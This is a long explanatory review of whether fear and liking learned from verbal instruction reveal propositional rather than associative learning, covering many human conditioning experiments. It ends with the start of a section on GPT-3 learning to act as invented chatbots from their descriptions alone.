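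The propositional theory can also explain effects of co-occurrence, but in a way that makes it much harder to test. A person might store both "this medicine prevents a rash" and "this medicine appears with a rash", and the second, simpler proposition might come to mind more easily. Heycke and Gawronski set this version aside because it would make the same predictions as a dual-process theory. That is a fair objection, but if both theories predict the same choices, an effect of co-occurrence is not by itself evidence for a link.

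### Statements marked false

Denial is an even simpler test, because it pairs the same words as the statement it denies. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone argued that people initially believe whatever they understand and need a further step to reject it. Their participants read two crime reports on a screen, knowing that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The false statements made the crime sound worse in one report and milder in the other. Some participants also had to watch for a particular digit while they read.

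People who could concentrate recommended similar prison terms for the two criminals. Distracted people recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime seem worse and about six when the statements made it seem milder. They knew what the red text meant, but they had apparently absorbed the false details and failed to discount them.

Later experiments narrowed the claim. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that many statements are uninformative when false. For example, learning that someone does not walk barefoot to work tells us almost nothing about them, but learning that someone does not own a television suggests a particular sort of person. When the denial was informative, distraction did not lead people to remember the statement as true. In *Plausibility Matters* (2022), Vorms, Harris and colleagues repeated one of Gilbert's experiments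 and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias toward belief did not hold for implausible statements. So people can lose track of a denial when they are distracted and the statement is plausible, but they do not automatically believe everything they understand.

Even without distraction, a correction may not undo what people have already inferred. In 1994 Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. People remembered the correction, yet many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained details of the fire, such as the thick smoke. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation of the fire, such as arson.

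The effect does not decide between the theories. People used the paint to explain the smoke, which looks more like a belief that has become separated from its correction than a mere link between paint and fire. But a dual-process theorist can say that the link survived the correction and might have brought the paint to mind, leaving people to work out the rest. The effect does show that people can go on using a statement after learning that it is false, and that someone who fails to act on a denial may still have understood it.

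Kurdi, Weinreich and colleagues tested negated adjectives in *Logical operations shape the formation of implicit attitudes* (2025) and found that negation also affects indirect evaluations. The timing of a qualification may matter as much as its content. Kurdi and Banaji told some people that a computer had paired faces and pictures at random, and told others that the pairings revealed the true nature of the two groups. People who were told beforehand that the pairings were random learned less from them. Telling people afterwards had no detectable effect on their indirect attitudes.

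## Why is instructed learning taken as evidence for propositions?

A person can come to fear a blue square, or to like an invented group, after reading a description. In 2009 Mitchell and colleagues used results like these to support a broader claim, that people also form propositions when they learn from experiencing events together. On this view, someone who keeps getting shocks after seeing a blue square fears it because she has concluded that shocks follow it, not because repetition built a separate link between the two.

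Mitchell and colleagues drew on several kinds of evidence. The part of their argument that rests on instruction has roughly four steps:

1. Someone who reads that a shock will follow the blue square, and believes it, has a proposition about how the two are related. She has experienced no pairings that could have built a link.
2. That proposition is enough to make her sweat and blink harder when the square appears, and not only to make her say that she expects a shock.
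3. People who get real shocks usually come to believe the same proposition, and people who never notice the pattern tend not to become afraid.
4. Fear from real shocks resembles fear from words in other ways too, and words can change it.

They conclude that the simplest explanation is that a proposition produces the fear in both cases, with no need for a second mechanism that forms links automatically. But they accept that unconscious processes of memory and perception play a part. Once a woman has concluded that the square means a shock, she may remember this and start to sweat without thinking it through again.

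The third step is the least secure. Mertens and De Houwer, in *Potentiation of the startle reflex is in line with contingency reversal instructions*, cite several studies in which only people who had noticed the pattern learned to sweat at the cue. For the startle reflex, studies have had conflicting results on whether people have to notice the pattern. The four steps also don't logically guarantee the conclusion, because two processes could produce similar fears. The argument therefore depends on how well a two-process theory can explain the same results.

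### Three predictions

In their 2018 review, Mertens and colleagues compare the single-process view with a strong dual-process theory. According to that theory, real shocks train a fast, automatic system in the amygdala that works independently of language. People can also learn about danger consciously, but this mainly affects their beliefs and the fear they report. The two theories make different predictions about instructions in three areas.

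If all fear learning is propositional, an instruction should in principle produce every kind of fear response as effectively as pairings do. In practice it may be less effective, because a listener has to find the warning believable and relevant to her, whereas someone who has just felt the shock doesn't need to be convinced. The strong dual-process theory predicts that words will have little or no effect on defensive reflexes. The startle results are strong evidence against this, since researchers had regarded startle as one of the most automatic signs of fear. But the results don't show that words are as powerful as shocks, and only a few experiments have compared the two directly.

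The single-process view also predicts that the same conditions will strengthen or weaken a fear, whichever way a person learned it. The review finds that both kinds of fear spread to similar things, fade when no shock comes and return under the same circumstances. The only difference it identifies concerns cues that people can barely see. But most of these comparisons are between separate experiments, which may differ in other ways. Two processes would also be likely to produce some similarity, because any useful system for predicting danger would respond to things that resemble a threat and respond less once the threat stopped.

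Finally, if words and shocks feed into one process, words should be able to change a fear that came from shocks, whereas they should have little effect on it if the two processes are independent. The review describes a great deal of evidence against independence. For example, Field and Storksen-Coulson told children frightening things about an unknown animal, then made something move suddenly in a box that supposedly contained it. These children avoided the animal more than children who had only heard the information or only had the scare.

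Instructions can also determine which new stimuli people fear. Vervliet and colleagues told some people that shape mattered and others that colour did, then gave them all shocks after a yellow triangle. The first group later feared a blue triangle more than a yellow square, and the second group did the opposite. Ahmed and Lovibond got the same result when they gave the instruction after the shocks, so it can't be explained by people attending only to the instructed feature during the shocks and learning nothing about the other. People must have learned something about both features and used the instruction to decide which to rely on. A dual-process theorist could still reply that people had formed links between each feature and the shock, and that the instruction directed their attention to one feature during the test.

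### Which cue was to blame?

Suppose someone eats prawns and peanuts at the same meal and falls ill. If she later eats prawns alone and feels fine, she will probably start to suspect the peanuts, although she has not eaten any since. In 2003 Lovibond tested whether people revise their fears in the same way.

Lovibond used four cues, A, B, C and D. In one experiment, people saw A and B together, followed by a shock, and C and D together, also followed by a shock. Then they saw A alone, with no shock. When he tested B and D separately, people expected a shock more strongly after B than after D, and their skin conductance rose more. Yet B and D had each been shown with one other cue and followed by a shock, and neither had been shown again before the test.

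On the propositional explanation, people reason that something in the first pair must have caused the shock, and it wasn't A, so it was B. In the other pair, either C or D could have caused the shock, so people have less reason to fear D.

Rescorla and Wagner's associative theory, in which learning depends on surprise, makes a different prediction. Their rule gives the change in the strength of a cue's link to the shock after each trial:

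ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link. α and β set the speed of learning and depend on how noticeable the cue and the shock are. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, which is 1 when there is a shock and 0 when there isn't. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the part in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the cues together led the learner to expect.

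Suppose all four cues are equally noticeable and αβ is 0.2. On the first trial with A and B, neither has any strength, so each gains 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. Their total is now 0.4, so on the second trial each gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12. The gains keep shrinking until the total reaches 1, with A and B at 0.5 each. C and D also end at 0.5 each.

Then A appears alone without a shock. Its strength changes by 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.1, which leaves it at 0.4. Over further trials it falls to zero. The rule changes the strength only of cues that are present, so B stays at 0.5, the same as D, but people feared B more than D.

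In 1994 Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed a repair to the associative account, in which a cue's strength also changes when the cue is absent but expected, in the opposite direction to the strengths of the cues that are present. Seeing A brings B to mind because the two appeared together earlier. If the learning rate for an absent cue is −0.1, the first trial with A alone changes B's strength by −0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.05. By the time A's strength has fallen to zero, B's has risen to 0.75. D's strength does not change, because A never appeared with D and so does not bring it to mind.

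| Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A with B, and C with D, have each led to shock | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After A alone without shock, original rule | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After A alone without shock, repaired rule | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The repaired rule gives the right order, so this experiment by itself does not show that people reason about the cues. Nor is it the only associative explanation available, since Ghirlanda (2005), in *Retrospective revaluation as simple associative learning*, offers another. (Retrospective revaluation is the general name for learning about a cue from later events that don't include it.)

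Lovibond's other two experiments are harder to explain in this way. In one, people only read that A with B, and C with D, would lead to a shock, and then that A alone would not. They still feared B more than D, as shown by both their expectations of shock and their skin conductance. In the other, people got real shocks with both pairs, and then the experimenter told them that A was safe. Again they feared B more than D.

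Both versions of the rule calculate changes in strength from trials on which cues and outcomes actually occur. When people read that A is safe, there is no trial with A alone, so neither version predicts a change in B's strength. The revised version can explain the written experiments only if reading about an event, or imagining it, has much the same effect as experiencing it.

Boddez and colleagues tried the opposite instruction. After giving people real shocks with both pairs, they told them that A caused the shock and had done so all along. People then expected a shock less after B than after D. Skin conductance provided no evidence on this, because it had not shown any learning in this experiment.

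Reasoning explains this result less directly than Lovibond's. If A is safe, B must cause the shocks, but if A causes shocks, B might cause them too. People can rule B out only if they assume that two causes together would have produced a stronger shock than one. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments in which people discounted the second cue more readily when they had reason to think that effects add up. Neither version of the rule includes such a belief. But Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Beckers and colleagues, who reported that rats were similarly sensitive to whether effects add up. Either rats also reason about causes, or this sensitivity is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

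### Reversing a fear with a sentence

If fear depends on what people believe about a cue, new information should be able to reverse it at once. Experiments since the 1960s have tested this by giving people shocks after one of two cues, then telling them that shocks will now follow the other cue instead. Several found that skin conductance changed to match what people were told.

Costa, Bradley and Lang had shown that instructions could switch startle responses on and off, but their volunteers had learned the fear from words. Mertens and De Houwer tested whether instructions would have the same effect after real shocks. They told 36 students that shocks could follow four of six shapes. They then gave shocks with two of those four, on three of their six appearances, and never with the other two. Next, they told the students that some of the dangerous shapes were now safe and one of the safe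 shapes was now dangerous. They gave no shocks in this second phase.

The startle reflex changed completely in line with the new instructions. Among the shapes now described as dangerous, startle did not detectably differ between those that had previously come with shocks, those that had only carried a warning and those that had been safe. The data favoured no difference by about nine to one. Skin conductance changed in line with the new instructions for the other shapes, but not for those that had really come with shocks. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern from the dual-process theory, which treats startle as the product of automatic learning and skin conductance as a sign of conscious expectation.

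Mertens and De Houwer suggest that the students may have become wary of the shapes that had actually hurt them. That may be right, although the students said they no longer expected a shock from those shapes. They had also done more than read a sentence, because before each phase they had to pass a test on which shapes were dangerous, and anyone who made a mistake read the instructions again.

Mertens, Boddez and colleagues did use a short announcement in their experiment with 102 students. A shock had followed one shape on six of its eight appearances and had never followed the other. The students were then told that this relationship would be reversed. No new shock came until after the third appearance of the newly dangerous shape, so responses to the first two appearances of each shape show the effect of the announcement alone.

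On a scale where each person's average blink is 50, the students' blinks fell from 50.3 to 47.0 at the formerly dangerous shape and rose from 45.8 to 52.2 at the formerly safe one. Skin conductance also fell at the formerly dangerous shape, from 0.40 to 0.32, and rose at the formerly safe one, from 0.20 to 0.41. The shape that had come with shocks now produced the smaller reaction on both measures.

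More of the change came from the new fear, though, than from the loss of the old one. Skin conductance at the formerly dangerous shape dropped by only 0.08 and stayed well above the level that the safe shape had produced earlier. Some of the old fear may have survived, or the announcement may have made people more tense in general, but we can't tell which from the averages.

In a 2011 experiment by Raes and colleagues, the crucial message was about a technical fault, not the cue. The researchers repeatedly showed participants a square of one colour followed by a loud noise, then showed the square without the noise until the participants' fear began to fade. The experiment then stopped, apparently because of a technical fault. After a minute, the researchers told half the participants only that the fault had been fixed. They told the others that it had also prevented the noises from playing.

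In the second group, skin conductance and expectation of the noise rose sharply when the square returned. The explanation had changed how they interpreted the run of squares without noise. Such a run is good evidence that the square has become safe, but not if the loudspeaker was broken. Zeng and colleagues independently replicated the result in 2015.

Both groups had the same interruption, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But only one group heard the noise mentioned, and a reminder of something unpleasant might revive a fading fear without any reasoning. A better comparison would remind everyone of the noise but give only some of them a reason for its absence.

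### Is a sentence just another pairing?

The first step of the argument assumes that someone who has only read a warning has had no pairings of the cue and the shock. Field questioned this in 2006, because the warning itself puts the words for the cue and the shock close together. If reading a word activates the idea it stands for, both ideas become active at almost the same time, which is the condition for forming a link in an associative theory.

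This might explain a simple warning, but it doesn't explain the reversal experiment. Half of the announcement to the 102 students read "The square WILL now NOT be followed by the electric shock", and the other half said that the circle sometimes would be. (The shapes were swapped for some students.) Both halves put the name of a shape close to the words "electric shock", so if only closeness mattered, both shapes should have become more frightening by about the same amount. Instead, fear of one shape fell and fear of the other rose.

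De Houwer describes a similar test of liking by Peters and Gawronski, in which people saw photographs of strangers with words such as "friendly". They knew in advance that the opposite of each word was true for some of the strangers. They preferred those strangers when the words had been negative, even on quick, indirect measures. Zanon and colleagues' antonym instruction also reversed people's preferences when it came before the pairings, but only weakened them when it came afterwards.

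De Houwer explains the effect of timing without appealing to associative links. People may at first assume that things shown together are alike, and may be unable to fully discard that assumption when they learn otherwise. An associative theorist would say that the pairings had already formed a link by then. Either way, when people knew the relation from the start, the closeness of the words did not determine what they liked.

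A more sophisticated associative theory could treat "not" as a signal that changes the effect of the words around it, since people have years of experience with denials. But it would also have to explain how people apply that signal to the right shape and the right outcome. A theory that explained this would already include much of the information about relations that propositions were supposed to add.

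Imagery is a more promising explanation of how words could form links. Perhaps a person who reads the warning pictures the blue square and then the shock, and this imagined pairing forms the link. There is some evidence that imagined pairings matter. In 1974 Yaremko and Werner gave people one tone and one shock, either together or well apart. Some people then repeatedly imagined the tone with the shock straight after it, while others imagined the two separately. Those who imagined the pairing later sweated more at the tone, even if they had experienced the tone and shock apart.

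With the repaired rule, imagery could even explain Lovibond's written experiment. Someone who pictured A and B with a shock, C and D with a shock, and then A alone without one would come to fear B more than D, without having to infer that B caused the shock.

Sudden reversals are harder for this explanation to account for. At the learning rate used above, each imagined trial without a shock would remove only a fifth of a cue's strength, so it would take about ten to remove nine-tenths of it. A faster rate would help, but then a few real trials without shocks should remove a fear just as quickly. Also, people can only imagine the right events if they have understood the sentence. Someone who reads "The square will not be followed by a shock" pictures a square and no shock only because they know what "not" applies to. So an explanation based on imagery still needs propositions at the first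 step. A link could then produce the fear, but Yaremko and Werner's result neither excludes nor establishes this, because imagining a shock after the tone may also make people expect one.

### Can propositions and links both cause fear?

Even if instructions work entirely through propositions, real shocks could produce the same effect through a different process.

Dual-process theorists can also point to cases where people seem to switch between links and propositions. McLaren and colleagues discuss an effect called peak shift. Suppose someone learns to respond to one shade of green but not to a slightly bluer one. Later she may respond most strongly to a shade yellower than the green she learned to respond to. Associative theories predict this because some of the tendency not to respond spreads from the bluer shade to that green, and less of it reaches shades further away. McLaren and colleagues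 report that people may show a peak shift but follow a rule instead when they have the time and opportunity to work out how the stimuli are related. If people follow a rule whenever they have one, instruction is a poor way to look for links, because it gives them the rule at the start.

Mertens and colleagues compared instruction and experience directly in 2016 and found that real pairings could increase fear beyond the effect of the instructions. That extra fear might come from a link, or people might believe a warning more firmly once it has come true. After an unexpected shock, fear returned to a similar degree whether or not people had experienced the pairings, which suggests that any additional link had a limited effect.

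The argument also leaves some doubt about how people acquire a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that associative learning can produce beliefs as well as links, so repeated shocks might lead someone to believe, without any reasoning, that the square is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that reasoning produces the belief. Mertens, Boddez and colleagues acknowledge that people's responses to instructions do not directly support this claim.

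Both theories have become flexible enough to explain most of these results. A weaker dual-process theory allows conscious expectations to influence sweating and blinking, so an instruction can change part of a response while a link maintains the rest. A single-process theorist can explain differences between measures by saying that a blink depends on a quick judgement about the present moment, and a rating on a judgement over a longer period. In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, a reply to critics, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond (2009) challenged their opponents to specify the two systems clearly enough to test. That demand is fair, but the single-process theory also needs to be more specific. For example, it predicts that people will fear B more than D, but not how much more.

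Instructed learning refutes the idea that automatic responses such as startle depend only on pairings and are unaffected by what people know. It also makes the single-process theory simpler than its rival, since propositions can explain much of what psychologists once explained with associative links. A dual-process theorist needs to find learned responses that persist when people sincerely believe the danger has gone, or responses that pairings can produce but words cannot.

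## Which learned responses does instruction fail to produce or remove?

Psychologists have reported fears that persist after people are told the danger has passed, and responses that only experience produces. In their 2018 review, Mertens and colleagues mostly favor the single-process theory but acknowledge several such findings. Later experiments have weakened the evidence for some of these findings. Others have held up, though researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

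### After the all-clear

In instructed extinction, an experimenter gives people shocks after a cue and then tells them that there will be no more. In most experiments, their fear of the cue disappears at once on every measure. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt reported an exception in 2012. Telling people that the shocks had ended immediately reduced their skin conductance response to the cue, but they still blinked harder when they saw it. The strong dual-process theory predicts this pattern.

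Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, tested the same idea with two faces, one of which had been paired with shocks. Before the extinction trials, they told one group nothing, told a second that no more shocks would come, and told a third the same thing and also removed the shock electrode. Skin conductance responses stopped at once in both informed groups, but startle took longer to settle. Startle blinks stayed measurably stronger than on the final trial until the fifth trial in the uninformed group, the third in the group that was only told, and the second in the group that also had the electrode removed.

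This delay may reflect tension whenever a face appeared, rather than fear of the face that had come with shocks. On the first trial after the announcement, people who still wore the electrode blinked harder while looking at either face than they did between faces. The difference was 4.6 points for the face that had come with shocks and 3.9 for the one that never had, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. A link between the first face and the shock doesn't explain the reaction to the second. Over all 12 trials, only the face that had come with shocks reliably strengthened their blinks, but by just 1.5 points.

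Removing the electrode may help because people still wired to the machine might reasonably doubt the announcement that the shocks are over. Among people without the electrode, the data for the whole phase favoured no effect of the faces on startle by about four to one.

The next day, people in all three groups again blinked harder at the face that had come with shocks. The announcement had concerned only the first day's trials, so people had no assurance about the second. Their response therefore may not show, as a dual-process theorist could argue, that the announcement left the underlying association unchanged. Reattaching the electrode also affected their blinks far more than which face they saw. Wendt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating the safety information on the second day did reduce the return of fear, as measured by skin conductance.

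Words alone did remove the startle response to a cue in two 2015 studies by Luck and Lipp and in Mertens and De Houwer's reversal experiment. So the result that has held up is a short delay, which is much weaker evidence for a separate system than a fear that words cannot remove would be. Instructed extinction does seem less complete after very intense shocks, but such shocks also give people more reason to remain wary.

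### Snakes and spiders

In 1977, Hugdahl and Öhman reported that telling people the shocks were over completely removed their fear of pictures of harmless things but did not reduce their fear of pictures of snakes and spiders. This seemed to fit the idea that people have an evolved system for fearing ancient dangers, and that instruction cannot affect it.

A 1978 follow-up by Hugdahl makes that interpretation harder to accept. Participants were only told that a shock would follow a picture, and never experienced the two together. Their fear of snakes and spiders still persisted after Hugdahl told them the shocks were over and removed the electrodes, so a link built by real pairings can't have kept it going.

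In *Can prepared fear conditioning result from verbal instructions?*, Mertens, Raes and De Houwer point out problems with both studies. One group saw only frightening animals and another saw only harmless things, so the first group may have been more anxious throughout. The studies also did not ask people how strongly they expected a shock. People might have continued to expect a shock more from a snake than from a flower, in which case their reactions would have matched their beliefs.

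In their own experiments, Mertens and colleagues showed each person two frightening animals, a snake and a spider, and two others, a bird and a butterfly. They said that a shock would sometimes follow one animal from each pair. They tested 37 students in the first experiment but excluded eight, mostly for not believing the instructions. In the remaining 29, fear appeared, faded and returned in much the same way for both kinds of animal.

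In the second experiment, people received some of the shocks they had been warned about. The extra fear appeared for the snake or spider that people had only been warned about. If an evolved system learns from real shocks, the extra fear should have been greater for the animal paired with them.

Several attempts to repeat the original result have failed, and explicit instructions have removed fear of snakes and spiders as completely as fear of harmless things. By 2018, only about a third of published studies had found that fear of such animals was harder to extinguish.

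### Faces too brief to see

Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared three ways of learning to fear a face, looking for a fear response that instruction fails to produce. One group got shocks with the face, another watched a film of someone else getting them, and a third was only told to expect between one and three shocks with it. When people could see the face clearly, their skin conductance rose by a similar amount in all three groups.

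The researchers also masked the faces by showing each one very briefly and then immediately replacing it with another image, so that people were not aware of having seen it. The masked face still raised skin conductance in people who had experienced or watched the shocks, but not in people who had only heard the warning. This is the only difference between instructed and experienced fear that Mertens and colleagues reported in their review, and they cited no other study that had tested it.

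Masking is difficult to do well. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, reviewed 41 studies that tried to hide the connection between a cue and a shock, to see whether people can learn a fear without noticing that connection. Olsson and Phelps instead asked whether an existing fear appears when people cannot see the cue, but many of the same problems could affect both kinds of study. For example, some people can clearly see an image that lasts only 33 milliseconds.

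The order of trials can also help people predict shocks. Experimenters usually avoid long runs of shocks, so a shock is more likely after a trial without one. Someone who learns this pattern may sweat before shocks even without recognising the picture.

The criterion for unawareness also matters. In one study, researchers counted eight of the ten people who saw masked pictures as unaware because their shock ratings did not differ widely between the two cues. When Mertens and Engelhard required only that people rate a shock as more likely than not after one cue and less likely than not after the other, four of the eight were at least partly aware.

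Better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness, and the pattern of published results suggested that some negative findings were never published. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there was no convincing evidence for such learning. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli*, however, reports that people learned to fear subliminal pictures of snakes and of wallabies equally well. If that result is right, people can learn fears unconsciously, including fears of things that were not dangerous to their ancestors.

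Olsson and Phelps found a difference between instruction and experience that would be important if it were reliable. But it comes from a single study with a technique that often fails, so it is only weak evidence for a second process.

### What do real shocks add to a warning?

To find out what experience contributes, researchers need two cues that people believe are equally dangerous, only one of which has been followed by a shock. Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) created such a pair in *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*. They showed 32 students three snowflake patterns and said that a shock would sometimes follow two of them but never the third.

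In a training phase, one of the two dangerous patterns came with real shocks. The other came with a picture of a lightning bolt, and the researchers explained that they did not want to give people too many shocks during training. They then said that the real experiment was starting and that every shock would now be delivered. They gave none, so the second pattern never came with a shock.

At first, people reported more fear of the pattern that had come with real shocks. But they expected a shock equally after both patterns, and their skin conductance rose by a similar amount. This is nearly the reverse of what the strong dual-process theory predicts, since experience affected the fear people reported but not their bodily response.

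Mertens and colleagues, whose 2016 comparison also included startle, likewise found that real pairings could add to instructed fear. Raes and colleagues explain why neither theory predicts how large the addition will be. If a warning forms a link, that link may be weak enough for real shocks to strengthen, or it may already be as strong as it can get. If a warning instead produces a belief, shocks can make people more certain of it only if they did not already fully believe it.

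Brain scans show a clearer effect of experience. Atlas and colleagues (2016) scanned people while the cue that signaled shocks and the safe cue repeatedly switched roles. They told one group about the switches and let the other discover them from the shocks. In the informed group, activity in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions that help people learn what is valuable or harmful, changed in line with the instructions. Activity in the amygdala followed the shocks people received, and did so similarly in both groups.

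Braem and colleagues (2017) compared cues that people had only been warned about with cues that had also come with shocks. Patterns of activity in the right amygdala differed between the two, even though people expected shocks after both. Other regions involved in fear showed no such difference.

The amygdala can respond to a threat that people know only from words, as the blue-square experiment showed. These two studies suggest that it also responds to a cue's actual history, and that instructions don't erase this response. Dual-process theorists can reasonably count this as evidence for a separate record of experience, but the difference in brain activity could instead reflect people's conscious memory of which cue hurt them. The difference also may not affect how afraid people are, since experience had no detectable effect on skin conductance in the experiment by Raes and colleagues.

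### Expecting less but reacting more

In 1985 Pierre Perruchet found a way to make people's expectations and their conditioned responses move in opposite directions. His experiment used puffs of air to the eye to make people blink. McLaren and colleagues describe a 2012 version by McAndrew and colleagues that used shocks.

McAndrew and colleagues showed people the same picture many times and gave a shock at the end of half of the showings. The order was unpredictable and included runs of several showings in a row with a shock or without one. Each time the picture appeared, people rated how strongly they expected a shock while the researchers recorded their skin conductance.

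After several shocks in a row, people thought another was less likely, and after several pictures without a shock, they thought one was more likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, like thinking that a coin that has just landed heads three times will probably land tails. But their skin conductance increased over a run of shocks and decreased over a run without them.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts what happened to skin conductance. At the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier, a link with a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.6, 0.68 and 0.74 over three shocks in a row, or falls to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.26 over three pictures in a row without a shock. Each shock strengthens the link and each omission weakens it, because the rule doesn't include any expectation that luck will even out.

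If expecting a shock makes people sweat, they should sweat most when they most expect one. Single-process theorists can't easily give up that assumption, because Lovibond and Shanks used it to explain why people sweat more at a cue that signals a shock than at one that signals safety. Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond acknowledged that the Perruchet effect is among the best evidence for a second process.

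The effect is reliable. Mitchell and Lovibond were among the researchers who reproduced the original version in 2009 with additional controls. The main dispute is whether the bodily response reflects a link between the picture and the shock. Several recent shocks might instead make people jumpier in general, so that they would react more strongly to any picture that came next. McAndrew and colleagues used only one picture, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

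A second cue can help to separate the effect of a learned link from a general readiness to respond, because a link should affect the response to the cue that came with the shocks more than the response to another cue. Weidemann and colleagues used a second cue in a 2016 study with puffs of air. Recent puffs increased blinking, and the size of the increase did not detectably depend on how easily people could tell the cues apart, so a general readiness to blink probably produces part of the effect. The researchers thought that their results, together with earlier ones, were also consistent with a contribution from a link, but any such contribution is smaller and less certain than the original effect suggests.

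### When living through it differs from reading about it

McLaren and colleagues also draw on evidence from animals. They start with *Aplysia*, a sea slug that learns through changes in the connections between its sensory and motor neurons. They argue that if associative learning evolved in the slug, it would not be surprising to find it in other animals too. This makes a second, associative process in people more plausible, but it does not show that people have one, because changes in connections between neurons could also store beliefs.

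A more useful test is to describe an experiment to people and ask what they would conclude. If people who go through the experiment respond differently, their responses probably don't come from reasoning about its design. McLaren and colleagues point to an effect called unblocking. Suppose two shocks follow a light, and then only one shock follows the light and a tone together. In experiments of this kind, rats become more afraid of the added cue than rats that have received one shock throughout, even though the obvious conclusion is that the tone prevents a shock. Nicholas Mackintosh's associative theory, in which a cue can become easier or harder to learn about, predicted this result.

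Le Pelley, Oakeshott and McLaren found a similar effect in people in 2005. Their participants learned, one case at a time, which foods caused an allergic reaction in an imaginary patient. When the cases covered many foods in a random order, participants made the same apparently irrational judgement as the rats. They did not make it when they received the same information as a summary of the design.

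The researchers used many foods so that people would find it hard to keep track, but this leaves room for a propositional explanation. Someone who remembers that a food came before a reaction, but forgets that the reaction was milder than usual, may blame the food. They would be reasoning from incomplete information, much as in De Houwer's explanation of why people dislike a medicine that prevents a rash. People who read the summary were less likely to make this mistake because they didn't have to keep track of the foods themselves.

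In another experiment, McLaren and colleagues asked people to press a key as soon as one of two circles filled in. The colour of a square, the order of the previous circles, or both helped to predict which circle would be next, but the researchers didn't tell people this. People given only the colour cue became faster when the colour was informative. People given both cues learned the order but showed no sign of having learned the colours. Associative theories predict that a stronger cue will interfere with learning about a weaker one.

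Afterwards, these two groups identified the informative colours 45% and 44% of the time, no better than guessing. This seems to rule out conscious reasoning about the colours, although questions at the end of an experiment can miss knowledge that people had earlier but forgot.

Practice can also have effects that few people would predict from a description. Suret and McLaren trained people to tell apart two clearly different faces made by blending one face into another, and then gave them a harder pair with the correct answers swapped. People who had practised longer on the first pair did better than people who had spent the whole time on the harder pair, though one would expect long training on the old answers to make the new ones harder to learn. An associative theory can explain this if long practice teaches people to notice the features that matter, which still helps after the answers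 change. Learning what to notice need not involve a proposition, but it is more than a link between a face and an answer.

### Can different beliefs explain different responses?

Single-process theorists argue that two measures can disagree even when the same process controls both, because one person can hold several beliefs about the same cue and different responses may depend on different beliefs.

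One such response is dislike of a cue, which often persists after people have stopped expecting a shock. Boddez and colleagues (2017) told people that the more a grey square resembled one previously paired with shocks, the less likely a shock was. People's expectations followed this instruction, but their dislike still increased with a square's resemblance to the original, as it would have without the instruction.

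De Houwer, Mattavelli and Van Dessel (2019), in *Dissociations between Learning Phenomena do Not Necessitate Multiple Learning Processes*, suggest that how much people like a cue depends on whether they believe it sometimes occurs with something unpleasant, while how much they expect the unpleasant event depends on how well they believe the cue predicts it. A cue can sometimes occur with something unpleasant and still predict it poorly, as when a word appears with a scream eight times and alone eight times.

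Earlier experiments found that showing a cue alone more often makes people expect the outcome less but has little effect on how much they like the cue. Psychologists usually explained this by proposing that expectation and liking are learned through separate processes. De Houwer and colleagues tested whether words alone could produce the same difference. They told people that a nonsense word would come with a scream either eight times or four, and would also appear alone, so that the scream would follow the word 80% of the time for some people and 50% for others. People then saw the word once, without the scream, and rated it.

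In the first experiment, 181 people rated how much they expected the scream after the threatened word. The average rating was 6.4 out of 9 when they had read that the scream would follow 80% of the time, and 5.2 when they had read 50%. Liking depended on whether people had read that the word would come with the scream, but not on how often the word would appear without it. A second experiment with 208 people checked the results. Since nobody had heard the scream together with the word, separate processes for learning from pairings could not have caused this difference between expectation and liking.

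If people's liking for a face depends on beliefs other than whether it signals a shock, changing those beliefs should change the liking. Luck and Lipp (2018) paired a man's face with shocks, then told people something good about him, such as that he had been raising money for a homeless shelter. People immediately disliked the face less. News about the man's character bears more directly on whether to like him than news about whether his picture still signals a shock.

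The same reply could explain why startle sometimes lags behind skin conductance, if people take a few trials to revise the quick judgement behind a blink. The Perruchet effect is harder to explain this way. A single-process theorist would have to propose a belief that makes people sweat more after a run of shocks without making them expect another. "This picture has been bringing shocks lately" is one candidate, but the theory doesn't explain why this belief should control sweating while the gambler's fallacy controls the ratings. Researchers could adapt De Houwer's method to test this, by describing a run of shocks instead of delivering one and seeing whether people's skin conductance rises while their stated expectation falls.

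## Do language models act on descriptions when they have seen no examples?

Psychologists test whether instruction alone is enough by warning people of shocks and never delivering them. The equivalent test for a language model is to train it on descriptions of a behaviour, without examples, and see what it does. Berglund and colleagues tried this in 2023 with descriptions of invented chatbots and were surprised that it worked at all. Researchers have since used descriptions of the model itself, with effects ranging from large to undetectable.

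### Seven chatbots nobody had demonstrated

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answered in German. Raccoon replied to an adjective with its opposite, and Aardvark replied to the name of a country with its international calling code. In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot, then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, using a prompt that named the chatbot but not its task. GPT-3 responded correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before the training. The researchers attributed even that difference to errors in the automatic scoring of one task.

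Next, they had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways. For example, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" became "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no rewording contained an example of the task. GPT-3's accuracy rose to 17%.

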